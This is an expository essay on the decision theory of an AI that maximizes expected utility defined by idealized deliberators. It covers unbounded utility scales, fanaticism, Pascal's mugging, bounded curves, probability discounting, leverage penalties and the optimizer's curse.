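A fanatical AI can at least work out what to do. A worse problem is that the AI's actions may have no expected utilities to compare. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem covers only gambles with finitely many possible results. A deliberator can meet all its conditions and have an unbounded utility function, but *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the theorem doesn't prove she should maximize expected utility when there are infinitely many possible results. An AI that doesn't know the laws of nature may face such gambles.

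Peter de Blanc showed that expected utility can fail to converge when an AI uses algorithmic probability with an unbounded utility scale. Such an AI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about its environment and usually gives shorter programs a higher probability. AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. Suppose that for each number n, a program containing n produces a world worth n² points. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so the program's probability is roughly 1/n, and it adds about n points to the expected utility. The program for n equal to a million adds about a million points, and larger values of n add even more, so the sum grows without limit.

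A designer might hope to avoid this by penalizing long programs more heavily, but de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that this doesn't help. The proof requires only that every computable hypothesis has a positive probability and that a computable function sets a floor under these probabilities. It uses the function

$$B(k) = \text{the largest number that any of the first } k \text{ programs outputs}$$

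No computable function bounds B, and the floor is computable, so B exceeds one divided by the floor infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a positive or negative score whose size is at least one divided by their probability, and each changes the sum by at least one point. So a computable utility function always has finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing. If the agent's scale has no upper bound, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined, and if it also has no lower bound, they are all undefined.

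De Blanc lists four assumptions one could drop.

- The utility function in the 2009 theorem depends only on what the agent perceives, which is like caring about your perception of your friends and not about your friends. The deliberators score worlds, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, though de Blanc thinks it may be possible to extend the argument.
- The utility function could be uncomputable. For example, a sequence of perceptions could score the length of the shortest program that produces it. This has no upper limit, yet every policy has a finite expected utility. But it isn't what deliberators are likely to care about, and the 2012 proposal defined its number as the output of a computation.
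- The AI could consider fewer hypotheses.
- The scale could be bounded, which guarantees that the sum converges.

Defenders of unbounded scales usually prefer to change the probabilities. Wakker (1993) shows in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* that expected utility theory can include unbounded utilities along with familiar distributions such as the normal, whose extreme results are unlikely enough for the average to be finite. An AI could likewise restrict itself to beliefs under which the deliberators' scale has a finite average. But this seems the wrong way to form beliefs about physics. The AI would have to assign a low probability to physics allowing 10⁶⁰ people because a deliberator values them so highly, and an even lower probability if another deliberator valued huge populations more.

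### A lottery better than itself

In 2022, ten years after his first proposal for indirect normativity, Christiano argued that the problem doesn't depend on utility functions or on any particular probabilities. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, starts with an endless sequence of worlds, each more than twice as good as the one before. Let their scores be 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. (The argument needs only the preferences that these scores express.) Now consider this lottery:

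| World's score | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

We can replace each prize with a coin toss between the 0 world and the next world above that prize. A winner of the world worth 1, for example, instead gets an even chance of 3 or 0, which averages 1.5. Every prize improves, so the new lottery should be better. But the chance of the world worth 1 is now half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of the world worth 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and the 0 world has the remaining half. These are the original chances, so the lottery is better than itself.

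The argument has three assumptions: no lottery is both better and worse than another, there is an endless sequence of worlds like this one, and replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better, even if it has infinitely many parts. Christiano calls the last assumption dominance. The argument doesn't require transitivity or a deliberator who can rank every pair of lotteries.

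Someone could drop dominance and say that lotteries with infinite expected utility can't be compared. But then the AI has no reason to double the chance of every good world if its expected utility is already infinite. Christiano has a stronger result for scales with neither a top nor a bottom, which needs a weaker form of dominance. Suppose the scores are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each score by its chance gives

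$$0.5,\ -0.75,\ 1.125,\ -1.6875,\ 2.53125,\ \dots$$

If we pair the first term with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is negative. The lottery is then a mixture of smaller lotteries that are all worse than a world worth 0, so it should be worse than that world. If we leave the first term alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part is positive, so the lottery should be better than a world worth 0. To avoid this contradiction, a defender would have to say that a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than some world might not be worse than that world.

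Some readers preferred to allow only lotteries with finitely many possible results. One noted that physics may permit only finitely many different futures. Christiano doubts that much of unbounded utility would remain under this restriction. Even if each decision a person faces has finitely many results, there may be infinitely many decisions the person might face. The parents' decisions about how to raise that person would then affect infinitely many possible choices, so the parents would face a lottery with infinitely many possible results.

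For those who won't give up unbounded utility, Christiano thinks the most appealing option is to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. He later became somewhat more sympathetic to giving up dominance. Either option creates serious problems for the conversion. An AI that maximizes a probability-weighted average needs probabilities, and nobody has yet developed the alternative Christiano has in mind.

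### A ticket without a price

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, ask whether adding infinite numbers to the utility scale could help. They imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally and can buy a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble that pays in dollars. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, because even a version that pays nothing after n tosses is worth n dollars. But anything she values more than every finite sum, such as true love, is also worth more than the ticket, because the ticket is certain to pay a finite sum. So no certain outcome is worth exactly as much to her as the ticket. The same reasoning shows that no infinite number can be the ticket's utility, so adding infinite numbers doesn't help.

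Lin can also lose money in a way she could have foreseen. She has ticket A when someone in Long Beach offers her ticket B, a separate gamble of the same kind, plus $100 in exchange for it. The round trip costs $50, so she accepts and sets off. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. Ticket A, whose result she doesn't know, is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had paid. An AI that spends resources for the chance to switch between two such gambles on the future could waste them in the same way.

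Russell and Isaacs conclude that Lin violates what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if a person would prefer X to Y whatever the answer to a question turned out to be, the person should prefer X to Y before learning the answer, even if the list of possible answers is infinite. For finite lists, this is a standard principle of expected utility theory. Its defenders argue that people who violate it choose plans that are certain to turn out worse than an available alternative, or pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs argue that these reasons are just as strong when the list is infinite.

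A defender of unbounded scales could reply that rationality doesn't require a person's choices at different times to fit together, or could have the AI commit to a plan at the start. But a cautious deliberator with Buchak's risk function also changes her plans as she learns more, and she could use the same replies. A defender who relies on them can't easily tell her that only expected utility is consistent over time. The defender could also drop completeness, which Russell and Isaacs assume throughout.

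The principle rules out any endless sequence of gambles each at least twice as good as the last, including the verdict that doubling the number of flourishing lives always doubles the value. It still allows some infinite differences in value. For example, Maggie prefers any increase in her chance of visiting the aquarium to any chance of visiting the park, and cares about the park only to break ties. The principle allows this because her preferences don't require an endless sequence of ever better outings. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) represents such preferences with lists of bounded numbers, which are compared like words in a dictionary. A designer could in principle give an AI such lists instead of single scores, but the AI would then ignore every later number whenever two plans differed at all on the first.

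### Infinite worlds

The universe may be infinite, and some future civilization may find a way to create infinitely many good lives. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of some finite prize to any certain good. If an infinite prize is better than any finite one, the fanatic must also prefer the same tiny chance of the infinite prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession and describe a civilization that has to divide its resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to create infinite value. The search is hopeless, but the civilization may spend nearly everything on it unless it is completely certain of this. For now, the practical difference may be small, since a flourishing civilization is also in the best position to discover infinite value if it exists.

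Infinite worlds also cause trouble when the AI knows exactly what will happen. Suppose the deliberators accept two conditions for worlds with an endless series of generations: making one generation better off and none worse off improves the world, and swapping the fortunes of two generations makes no difference. *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Inter-generational Equity* proves that no function, bounded or unbounded, can assign a number to every such world and satisfy both conditions, so putting an upper limit on the scores doesn't help.

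### The case for fanaticism

Deliberators who reject fanaticism in favor of timidity face strange consequences too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might think that a 9.9% chance of saving lives is no better, however many lives it would save. If 99% of the winning draws instead saved 10,000 lives and the other 1% saved 999, the raffle would clearly be better. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each change was an improvement, this raffle is better than the original, and the timid person was wrong.

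Another of their arguments concerns places the AI can't affect. Suppose there is some chance that a distant galaxy contains n good lives. Option B creates n lives here with a tiny probability, but only if that galaxy is empty. Option C creates a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, but only if that galaxy is inhabited. C seems far better. Counting both galaxies, however, B makes it slightly more likely that n lives exist, while C might enormously increase a total that is already n. For some numbers, lives that neither option affects force a timid person to deny that C is better.

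Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 partly with an argument about the distant past. In it, a deliberator prefers a modest good for certain to a tiny chance of an enormous one, and she has no idea how much value there was in ancient India. If her uncertainty is wide enough, adding that unknown value to both options can make the long shot more likely to reach any given total, so she should choose it. But she may also know that she would choose the safe option after studying the history, whatever she learned. She must then either make a choice she knows she would reverse or let her choice today depend on ancient India.

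Jeffrey Sanford Russell found neither the argument about distant places nor the one about India convincing, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism itself. In Wilkinson's case, for example, Lin has exactly the preferences that a fanatic would have, and she too knows in advance that she will reverse her choice whatever she learns.

The argument about distant places relies on the principle that we can judge what happens in one galaxy separately from what happens in another. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two galaxies gets 2 points and which gets 2z, where z is the prize of a St Petersburg gamble that starts with the next toss. Taken alone, each galaxy faces an ordinary St Petersburg gamble. In a second plan, both galaxies get the prize z of that same gamble, so each again faces an ordinary St Petersburg gamble. The plans look equally good galaxy by galaxy,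 but the first produces 2 + 2z points in total and the second produces 2z, so the first always yields 2 points more. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, show more generally that a coherent person with an unbounded scale can't always be indifferent between gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

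A fanatic can limit both principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This seems to save the argument about distant galaxies, which needs only a few possible outcomes, but not the one about India, which depends on unbounded uncertainty. The raffle argument also survives. There is also some reason to distrust the intuition against fanaticism. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as 20,000. Deliberators with centuries to think might overcome such insensitivity to numbers and decide that fanaticism is correct. A designer therefore can't assume that long reflection will produce a bounded scale.

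### One deliberator with an unbounded scale

The AI's policy can become fanatical even if almost all the deliberators reject fanaticism. Suppose the AI averages the scores of a thousand deliberators who all give extinction 0 and Garden 1. For 999 of them, no world scores above 1. The last one scores worlds in proportion to their population, so a galaxy with 10²⁰ people scores ten billion. The AI can either secure Garden or take a gamble with probability p of creating that galaxy and otherwise cause extinction. Even if the other 999 think the galaxy is worthless, the AI takes the gamble whenever

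$$\frac{p \times 10^{10}}{1{,}000} > 1$$

A chance slightly above one in ten million is enough. Cutting her weight to a millionth doesn't solve the problem, because a world a million times as large restores her influence. Beckstead and Thomas use Harsanyi's theorem to make the general point that if one utility function in a weighted sum is unbounded, the sum is normally unbounded too, unless another function cancels it out. They apply this to moral views, where it is another way for a view with low credence to dominate. The AI's own doubt about the verdicts has the same effect, because if it thinks there is even a small chance that the deliberators would return an unbounded scale, that possibility can determine its choices.

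Her influence depends on how the designer combines the verdicts. If the designer fixes everyone's units with the same two anchor worlds, her scale remains unbounded. Range normalization removes her influence completely, even over choices between ordinary worlds. Taking the median would discard her extreme scores, as it would any minority's.

The AI may also find no ranking of its actions at all. Suppose a second deliberator thinks that crowded worlds are terrible, and more terrible the larger they are. As the AI considers ever larger and less likely worlds, a plan's expected score may then swing between positive and negative, as in Christiano's second lottery. If the AI adds up the terms of that lottery one by one, the running total is

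$$0.5,\ -0.25,\ 0.875,\ -0.8125,\ 1.71875,\ \dots$$

A real AI has to stop adding terms at some point. If doing nothing scores 0, the AI carries out the plan when it stops after an odd number of terms and rejects the plan when it stops after an even number. Neither deliberator has said where it should stop, and considering one more world would reverse its decision.

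## Bounding the scale or ignoring small probabilities

If every score lay between 0 and 1, it would hardly matter where the AI stopped adding terms. The worlds it had not yet considered could change a plan's expected score by no more than their total probability, which shrinks towards zero as it considers more worlds. A designer could instead leave the scale unbounded and have the AI ignore very small probabilities, or make the AI harder to convince that its actions affect enormous numbers of people.

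### A ceiling or a curve

Let v be the value of a world to the deliberator who counts flourishing people. Extinction is 0, Garden is 1, and a galaxy with 10²⁰ people is ten billion. Two simple ways to squeeze her scale into the range from 0 to 1 are

$$u = \frac{\min(v, c)}{c} \qquad \text{and} \qquad u = 1 - e^{-v/k}$$

The first caps the scale at c. The second rises more and more slowly and never reaches 1. Under the second, a world worth k scores 0.63, and a world worth 3k scores 0.95.

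With a ceiling of 1,000, the AI treats a thousand Gardens and a galaxy as equally good and would use no resources to turn one into the other. In exact arithmetic, the curve always gives the better world a higher score, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen digits, so it rounds the score to exactly 1 once v exceeds about 37k. Programmers can avoid this by storing the shortfall, e^(−v/k), instead of the score.

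Suppose the AI can either secure Garden or take a gamble that creates the galaxy with some probability and otherwise causes extinction. The limit determines how small a chance of the galaxy is enough:

| c or k | Lowest chance, ceiling | Lowest chance, curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never accepts | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
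| No limit | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |

For large values of k, 1/k is roughly the smallest chance for which the AI would stake Garden on *any* world, however good. The designer can therefore ask the deliberators for that chance and work backwards. If they say 20%, then

$$k = \frac{-1}{\ln(1 - 0.2)} \approx 4.5$$

But this one answer determines the whole curve. One Garden scores 0.2 and two Gardens score 0.36, so the AI would risk one Garden to get two only if the chance of success were at least 56%. If the deliberators would accept 51%, the curve needs a different shape.

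Either formula limits the St Petersburg gamble to a score of 1, and a stranger who raises an already enormous promise gains almost nothing by it. The drawback is that enormous improvements near the top of the scale count for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a scale on which ten billion extra years of happy life are already very close to the limit. In one gamble, heads brings those years and tails brings an hour of misery. In a second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. The first gamble scores higher on this scale, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years. If k is raised, the same problem arises with larger numbers.

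In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) shows that bounded theories also recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some, if they measure the value of a population by adding up its members' well-being. For instance, suppose ten billion people can each have one unit of well-being for certain, or a single coin toss can give them all 2.2 units or nothing. The toss gives each person an expected 1.1 units. But if k is ten billion units, the certain option scores 0.63 and the toss 0.44. A defender can reply that the toss might leave everyone with nothing at once. If each person had a separate toss, the total would almost certainly be close to eleven billion units, and the AI would accept the tosses. Some deliberators will think it right to treat a shared disaster as worse than the same number of separate ones.

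### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

An AI that scores whole worlds also scores their past, and on a bounded scale a good past may leave little room for improvement. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that a drawback of avoiding fanaticism is that our rankings depend on remote events we cannot affect, including those in ancient Egypt. This is the Egyptology objection, which has a counterpart in population ethics.

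With a different bounded curve, v/(v + 1), the AI's choice between adding one unit of value for certain and a 40% chance of adding ten depends on how much value already exists. If there was none before, the certain unit scores 0.5 and the gamble scores about 0.36 on average, so the AI chooses the certain unit. If archaeologists then discover that the past contained 100 units, the certain unit raises the score by about 0.0001 and the gamble raises it by about 0.00036 on average. The AI now chooses the gamble, even though both options still add the same amounts of value with the same probabilities.

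This doesn't happen with the exponential curve. If X is the value that the AI cannot affect, then

$$1 - e^{-(X+v)/k} = 1 - e^{-X/k}\,e^{-v/k}$$

Changing X multiplies every difference between scores by the same positive number, so it doesn't change any of the AI's choices. This holds even if the AI is unsure about X, as long as X is independent of what its actions achieve. Only straight lines and exponential curves have this property, and none of them is bounded both above and below. A designer who wants both bounds therefore has to accept that the AI's choices will depend to some extent on matters such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

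Even the exponential curve fails if the distant facts are connected to the effects of the action. In a case from Beckstead and Thomas, the historians of a utopia have good records of a happy past but can't rule out that an earlier generation forged them to hide its horrors. One option modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are right, and the other benefits a few people if the records are forged. Suppose the past contributes 30k if the records are right and nothing if they are forged. A small benefit then counts about ten trillion times as much if the records are forged, so the AI may well help the few and ignore everyone else, even though the scale was bounded to keep remote possibilities from dominating its choices.

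*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares a limit on the total value of the universe with a limit on the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the universe to contain so much value elsewhere that humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so with a limit on the total, the AI would treat our own future much as if its value had no limit. (With an exponential curve, this is true only if k is large compared with everything humanity can add.) On a linear scale, a civilization that fills the Milky Way reaches only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, because we could affect about 20 billion galaxies. The AI would then accept gambles with a very small chance of success. The designer could try to avoid this by limiting the difference humanity makes instead.

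Bounding the value of the difference humanity makes limits the influence of long shots, but Moorhouse and MacAskill note that it violates stochastic dominance. Under this principle, an option is at least as good as another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value. Suppose a distant galaxy is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of value. One plan adds 5 units either way, for a total of 5 or 15. A second plan adds 15.1 if the galaxy contains 0 and destroys 4.9 if it contains 10, for a total of 15.1 or 5.1. The second plan is better under the principle, but an AI that applies the exponential curve to its own contribution, with a k of 10, prefers the first because that plan never does damage.

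Philosophers still disagree about how strong the Egyptology objection is. Russell objected that fanatics run into similar trouble, and Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies that the objection's premises can be justified and that it remains compelling. A designer can probably accept a scale on which knowledge of the past only moves all the scores closer together, but it is harder to accept an AI that neglects everyone alive because of a conspiracy theory.

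### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this idea more recently. If p is a world's probability and ε is the threshold, the simplest version is

$$\text{use } p \text{ if } p \ge \varepsilon, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ if } p < \varepsilon$$

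If the AI ignores probabilities below one in a million, it can disregard a stranger's promise that has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being true, and the deliberators can keep a scale with no upper limit.

But the rule's effect depends on how finely the AI divides up the possibilities. Suppose a plan carries a 1% risk of extinction. If the AI distinguishes a million equally likely ways for this to happen, each has a probability of one in 100 million, so it ignores them all. This would happen constantly, because a world is a *complete* possible future, and hardly any future described in full detail has a probability above one in a million. An AI that followed the rule literally would therefore leave almost every world out of its calculation.

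Beckstead and Thomas describe a repair called tail discounting. The AI ranks the possible results from worst to best, sets aside a probability of ε at each end, and averages the rest. It uses the extremes only to break ties. This resembles the trimmed mean, but it trims by the probability of results instead of by credence in moral views. All the versions of extinction are now together at the bottom of the ranking, so splitting them up makes no difference, and the AI counts nearly all of the 1% risk. If ε is 1 in 1,024, the St Petersburg gamble is worth about 10 points.

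The rule gives strange results near the threshold. The AI prefers a chance slightly above ε of creating one life to a chance slightly below ε of creating 10⁸⁰ lives, even if the chances differ by only a few trillionths of a percent. The rule also allows some long shots. With a threshold of 0.00001, the AI would still give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of a sufficiently large one. A programmer would have to write down a number or a formula even for a vague threshold, which might seem less arbitrary than a precise one.

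Small risks can also add up. An AI with a threshold of one in a million would accept a one-in-10-million risk of extinction in return for a trivial benefit. If it takes such a risk 10 million times, humanity has a 63% chance of going extinct. The AI should therefore apply the threshold to its plan for the whole future, as it should with a cautious deliberator's risk function.

Even then, the AI may accept trades that leave it worse off. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that discounting violates both continuity and independence and so exposes people to money pumps. For a simple example involving independence, suppose the threshold is 1% and the AI holds a ticket with a 1.5% chance of winning. The prize is a 60% chance of 10 points, so the AI's overall chance of getting the points is 0.9%, which it treats as zero. It pays 0.01 points to change the prize to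 5 points for certain, because its chance of getting those is 1.5%, which is above the threshold. If the ticket wins, however, it prefers a 60% chance of 10 points to a certain 5, and pays again to change back. Whether or not the ticket wins, the AI ends up with what it would have had without trading, minus the fees.

An AI that looks ahead would refuse the first trade. But suppose it holds a ticket that lets it choose between the two prizes after winning. It expects to choose the 60% chance, which it now considers worthless. It would therefore swap this ticket for one with the same chance of winning a fixed 4.9 points, though keeping the first ticket and choosing the certain prize would have given it the same chance of 5. The AI could also try to avoid exploitation by making a plan at the start and following it whatever happens. Kosonen discusses various ways of avoiding exploitation and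 concludes that the money pump for independence makes discounting less plausible. Much of that discussion also applies to other theories that violate independence, such as Buchak's.

### Doubting claims of enormous influence

A third remedy, called a leverage penalty, changes the AI's beliefs. According to the encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested it in October 2007 in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. If N people's lives all depend on one person, almost none of them can be that person. So before looking at the evidence, anyone should assign a probability of only about 1/N to being in that position.

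A stranger who promises to save 10⁴⁰ people then starts with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, for an expected gain of one life. Promising 10⁶⁰ doesn't help, because the probability falls just as fast. If the AI then sees evidence that is L times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the probability rises to about L/N as long as this is small, and

$$\text{expected number of lives} \approx \frac{L}{N} \times N = L$$

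Evidence with a ratio of a million to one leads the AI to act as if a million lives were at stake, whatever number the stranger mentioned.

Adjusting the AI's beliefs about physics to fit whatever the deliberators value seemed wrong. A leverage penalty is easier to defend, because it depends on how many people could be in a special position and would be the same for deliberators with other values. For the same reason, it misses some cases entirely, such as a stranger's promise to make a *single* mind unimaginably happy.

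The leverage penalty is also slightly too small. If the AI considers promises to save 2, 4, 8 and so on people, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each promise adds one expected life and the sum is infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with a penalty for complicated hypotheses, which makes the later terms shrink. The combination avoids de Blanc's result if the deliberators' scores rise no faster than the number of people affected. That result requires the probabilities to stay above a computable floor, and probabilities that fall as fast as the largest numbers programs can output rise have no such floor.

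In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky described the main drawback. A badly dressed stranger asks for five dollars to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and the listener gives this a probability of less than one in a googolplex. The stranger then snaps their fingers, and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. Apparently the listener should still be certain that the offer is bogus, because overcoming those odds would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, far more than anyone could ever observe.

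For an AI that might shape the future, the numbers are smaller but the problem is more practical. If its actions affect 10²⁰ people, it has to overcome odds of 10²⁰ to one, which takes about 66 bits of evidence. An AI can easily observe that much, but the evidence also has to rule out other explanations, such as that its developers are testing it in a simulation. Otherwise, it may treat the real future as a remote possibility and neglect it.

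The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* describes extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising reason to keep one's wallet. But it concedes that penalizing large stakes won't stop every long-shot gamble, and that evidence may overcome the penalty. A leverage penalty may be a sensible part of how an AI forms beliefs, but a designer shouldn't rely on it alone to control an unbounded scale.

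### How far down the scale goes

The formulas for the ceiling and the curve ignored worlds worse than extinction. If extinction gets the lowest possible score, 0, then a galaxy full of torture also scores 0, and the AI is indifferent between them. Extinction therefore needs a score e between the lowest and highest scores. If the best world scores 1 and the worst 0, the AI prefers a gamble between them to extinction exactly when the chance of the best world is above e. With extinction at 0.5, the best and worst worlds are equally far from it, and a 51% chance of the best world is enough. With extinction at 0.99, the worst world is 99 times as far below extinction as the best is above it, and the chance must be more than 99%.

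Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower limit, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. A lower limit would also lead an AI to take terrible risks in worlds close to it. Suppose the exponential curve is mirrored for suffering, with a k of 1, and a world contains ten units of suffering. The AI would accept a 50–50 gamble between reducing this to nine and increasing it to a billion, because the world is so close to the limit that its score can hardly fall any further. The adjusted scores for states worse than death had a floor at −1 for a practical reason, but a floor for worlds would lead to gambles like this one.

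A distant lower limit, or none at all, has the opposite danger. If the worst world scores −10,000 and the best 1, with extinction at 0, the AI would choose extinction over a 99.98% chance of the best world and a 0.02% chance of the worst. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how much this matters with two options. The safe one has a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 90% chance of "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy and free people are alive at any time, and otherwise leads to extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Using their illustrative scores for the three views, and treating the near-best future as the best and dystopia as the worst, the expected scores are:

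| View | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Equal limits above and below | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Upper limit only | 0.77 | −999 |

If the AI averages the three views with equal weight, the safe option gets 0.53 and the ambitious one gets −333, so the view without a lower limit determines the result. The result also depends on the units. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that normalizing the views by variance makes the options nearly equal, while matching the views in pairs where they seem to agree makes the ambitious option far better.

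Most worlds contain both good and bad, so the designer also has to decide whether to apply the limits before or after combining the two. The AI could subtract the bad from the good and apply the curve to the result. But on such a scale, a million galaxies of flourishing and a million of equally intense suffering would be no better than extinction, and adding a common-sense utopia around one star could make the whole universe more than half as good as possible. Or the AI could apply one curve to the good and another to the bad, and add the two scores. If one common-sense utopia gets halfway to the upper limit, an equal amount of suffering gets halfway to the lower one. A civilization that fills every galaxy within reach then loses half its score because of one star system's worth of suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate curves the more natural method, preferably without any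 real limit on the bad, but such a scale would make the AI give overwhelming priority to removing the last traces of suffering.

### Whose scale to limit, and who decides

The designer can bound either each deliberator's scale or the combined one. In the earlier example, 999 of a thousand deliberators consider the galaxy worthless and one considers it worth ten billion Gardens, so the galaxy is worth about ten million Gardens on the combined scale. If the designer applies the exponential curve to this total with a k of 10, the galaxy scores almost 1 and Garden 0.095. The AI then stakes Garden on any chance of the galaxy above 9.5%. It no longer risks Garden for a tiny chance of the galaxy, but one deliberator in a thousand still determines which world counts as the best.

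If the designer instead limits each scale to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging, a single deliberator can raise the galaxy's average score by at most 0.001, and the AI keeps Garden. The overall score also remains a weighted sum, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. Applying a curve to the total instead can make the AI reject a gamble that every deliberator wants.

She does lose influence over ordinary choices, since Garden now scores 0.095 for her and 1 for her colleagues. The designer could restore her score for Garden to 1 by multiplying her scale by about 10.5. She would then have at most about ten times as much influence over the galaxy as each of her colleagues has over Garden, which seems a reasonable compromise. It is riskier to set the top of everyone's scale at the best *reachable* world, as range normalization may do. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that around the 1920s, astronomers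 began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the scales had been set this way, that discovery would have cut the weight of an unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been.

The definition of the AI's goal should include the limit, even if the designer expects the deliberators to choose a bounded scale. Arbital's function U can return any real number, so even a slight chance of an enormous score could decide what the AI does. A definition that accepts only numbers between 0 and 1 removes that possibility.

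Such a definition overrides deliberators who conclude, after centuries of thought, that value has no limit. This is awkward for indirect normativity, which was supposed to leave such questions to them. But the AI couldn't fully carry out their verdict anyway, because many of its plans would have no expected score. The designer can reasonably require *some* limit and let the deliberators decide where to put it. If they believe value is proportional to population, they can set k at 10²¹ Gardens, which makes the curve nearly straight across the 20 billion galaxies within reach. The AI would then give up Garden for a one in 10²⁰ chance of filling them all. The limit guarantees that every plan has an expected score, but it doesn't prevent fanaticism if the deliberators want it.

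A designer who finds that unacceptable has to choose k for the deliberators, and should admit that this is a moral judgment. A temporary limit is easier to defend. While the deliberators are thinking, the AI could use a low k, which makes it refuse to stake a good future on a small chance of a better one. If they later decide such gambles are worth taking, many of the opportunities will still be available.

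## What maximization does to errors in the scale

Even on a bounded scale, some scores will be wrong. The AI may mispredict what the deliberators would say, or the deliberators may misjudge a world. An AI that searches billions of worlds for the highest score will tend to find the mistakes that make a world look better than it is.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the AI estimates how the deliberators would score each world, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest estimate will still usually be too high, because a world is more likely to come first if the AI has overestimated its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who take such estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect to be disappointed.

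The more options there are, the larger the effect. If n worlds are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the winner's score is too high by slightly less than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

The exact averages, in standard deviations, are:

| Equally good worlds | Average error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
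| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 |

The error shrinks when the true values are further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options. If neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart, the average error is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the error is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

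When all the worlds are equally good, the AI overestimates the one it picks but loses nothing by picking it. Errors do harm when the AI scores some worlds less accurately than others. Suppose it correctly scores Garden at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. It also scores a thousand strange worlds that are all really worth 50, and its errors on these have a standard deviation of 10. The highest-scoring strange world gets about 82 on average, so the AI usually gives up Garden for a world that is 20 points worse.

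### Shrinking noisy scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with a prior, which describes what the AI expected before it saw the score. If the true values of strange worlds have mean m and standard deviation τ, and a world's estimated score is s, the best estimate of its true value is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(s - m)$$

With m = 50, τ = 5 and σ = 10, the AI keeps only a fifth of the original winner's distance from the mean. This lowers the winner's score from 82 to about 56, and Garden wins instead.

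If the AI is equally unsure about every world and has the same prior for all of them, it shrinks every score by the same fraction towards the same mean. On an interval scale, this doesn't change any of its choices, even between gambles. Shrinking the scores matters when the AI trusts some scores more than others.

It also depends heavily on the prior. With τ = 20, the winner's 82 becomes about 76, and the AI again gives up Garden. The AI can partly check τ against the scores. In the example, the thousand scores have a standard deviation of about 10, which is what errors alone would produce, so the strange worlds can hardly differ in value. Statisticians call this hierarchical modelling. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used it, as did a similar article published a year later. Some readers of the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and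 How to Beat It* were still uneasy because they didn't find it obvious which prior to use.

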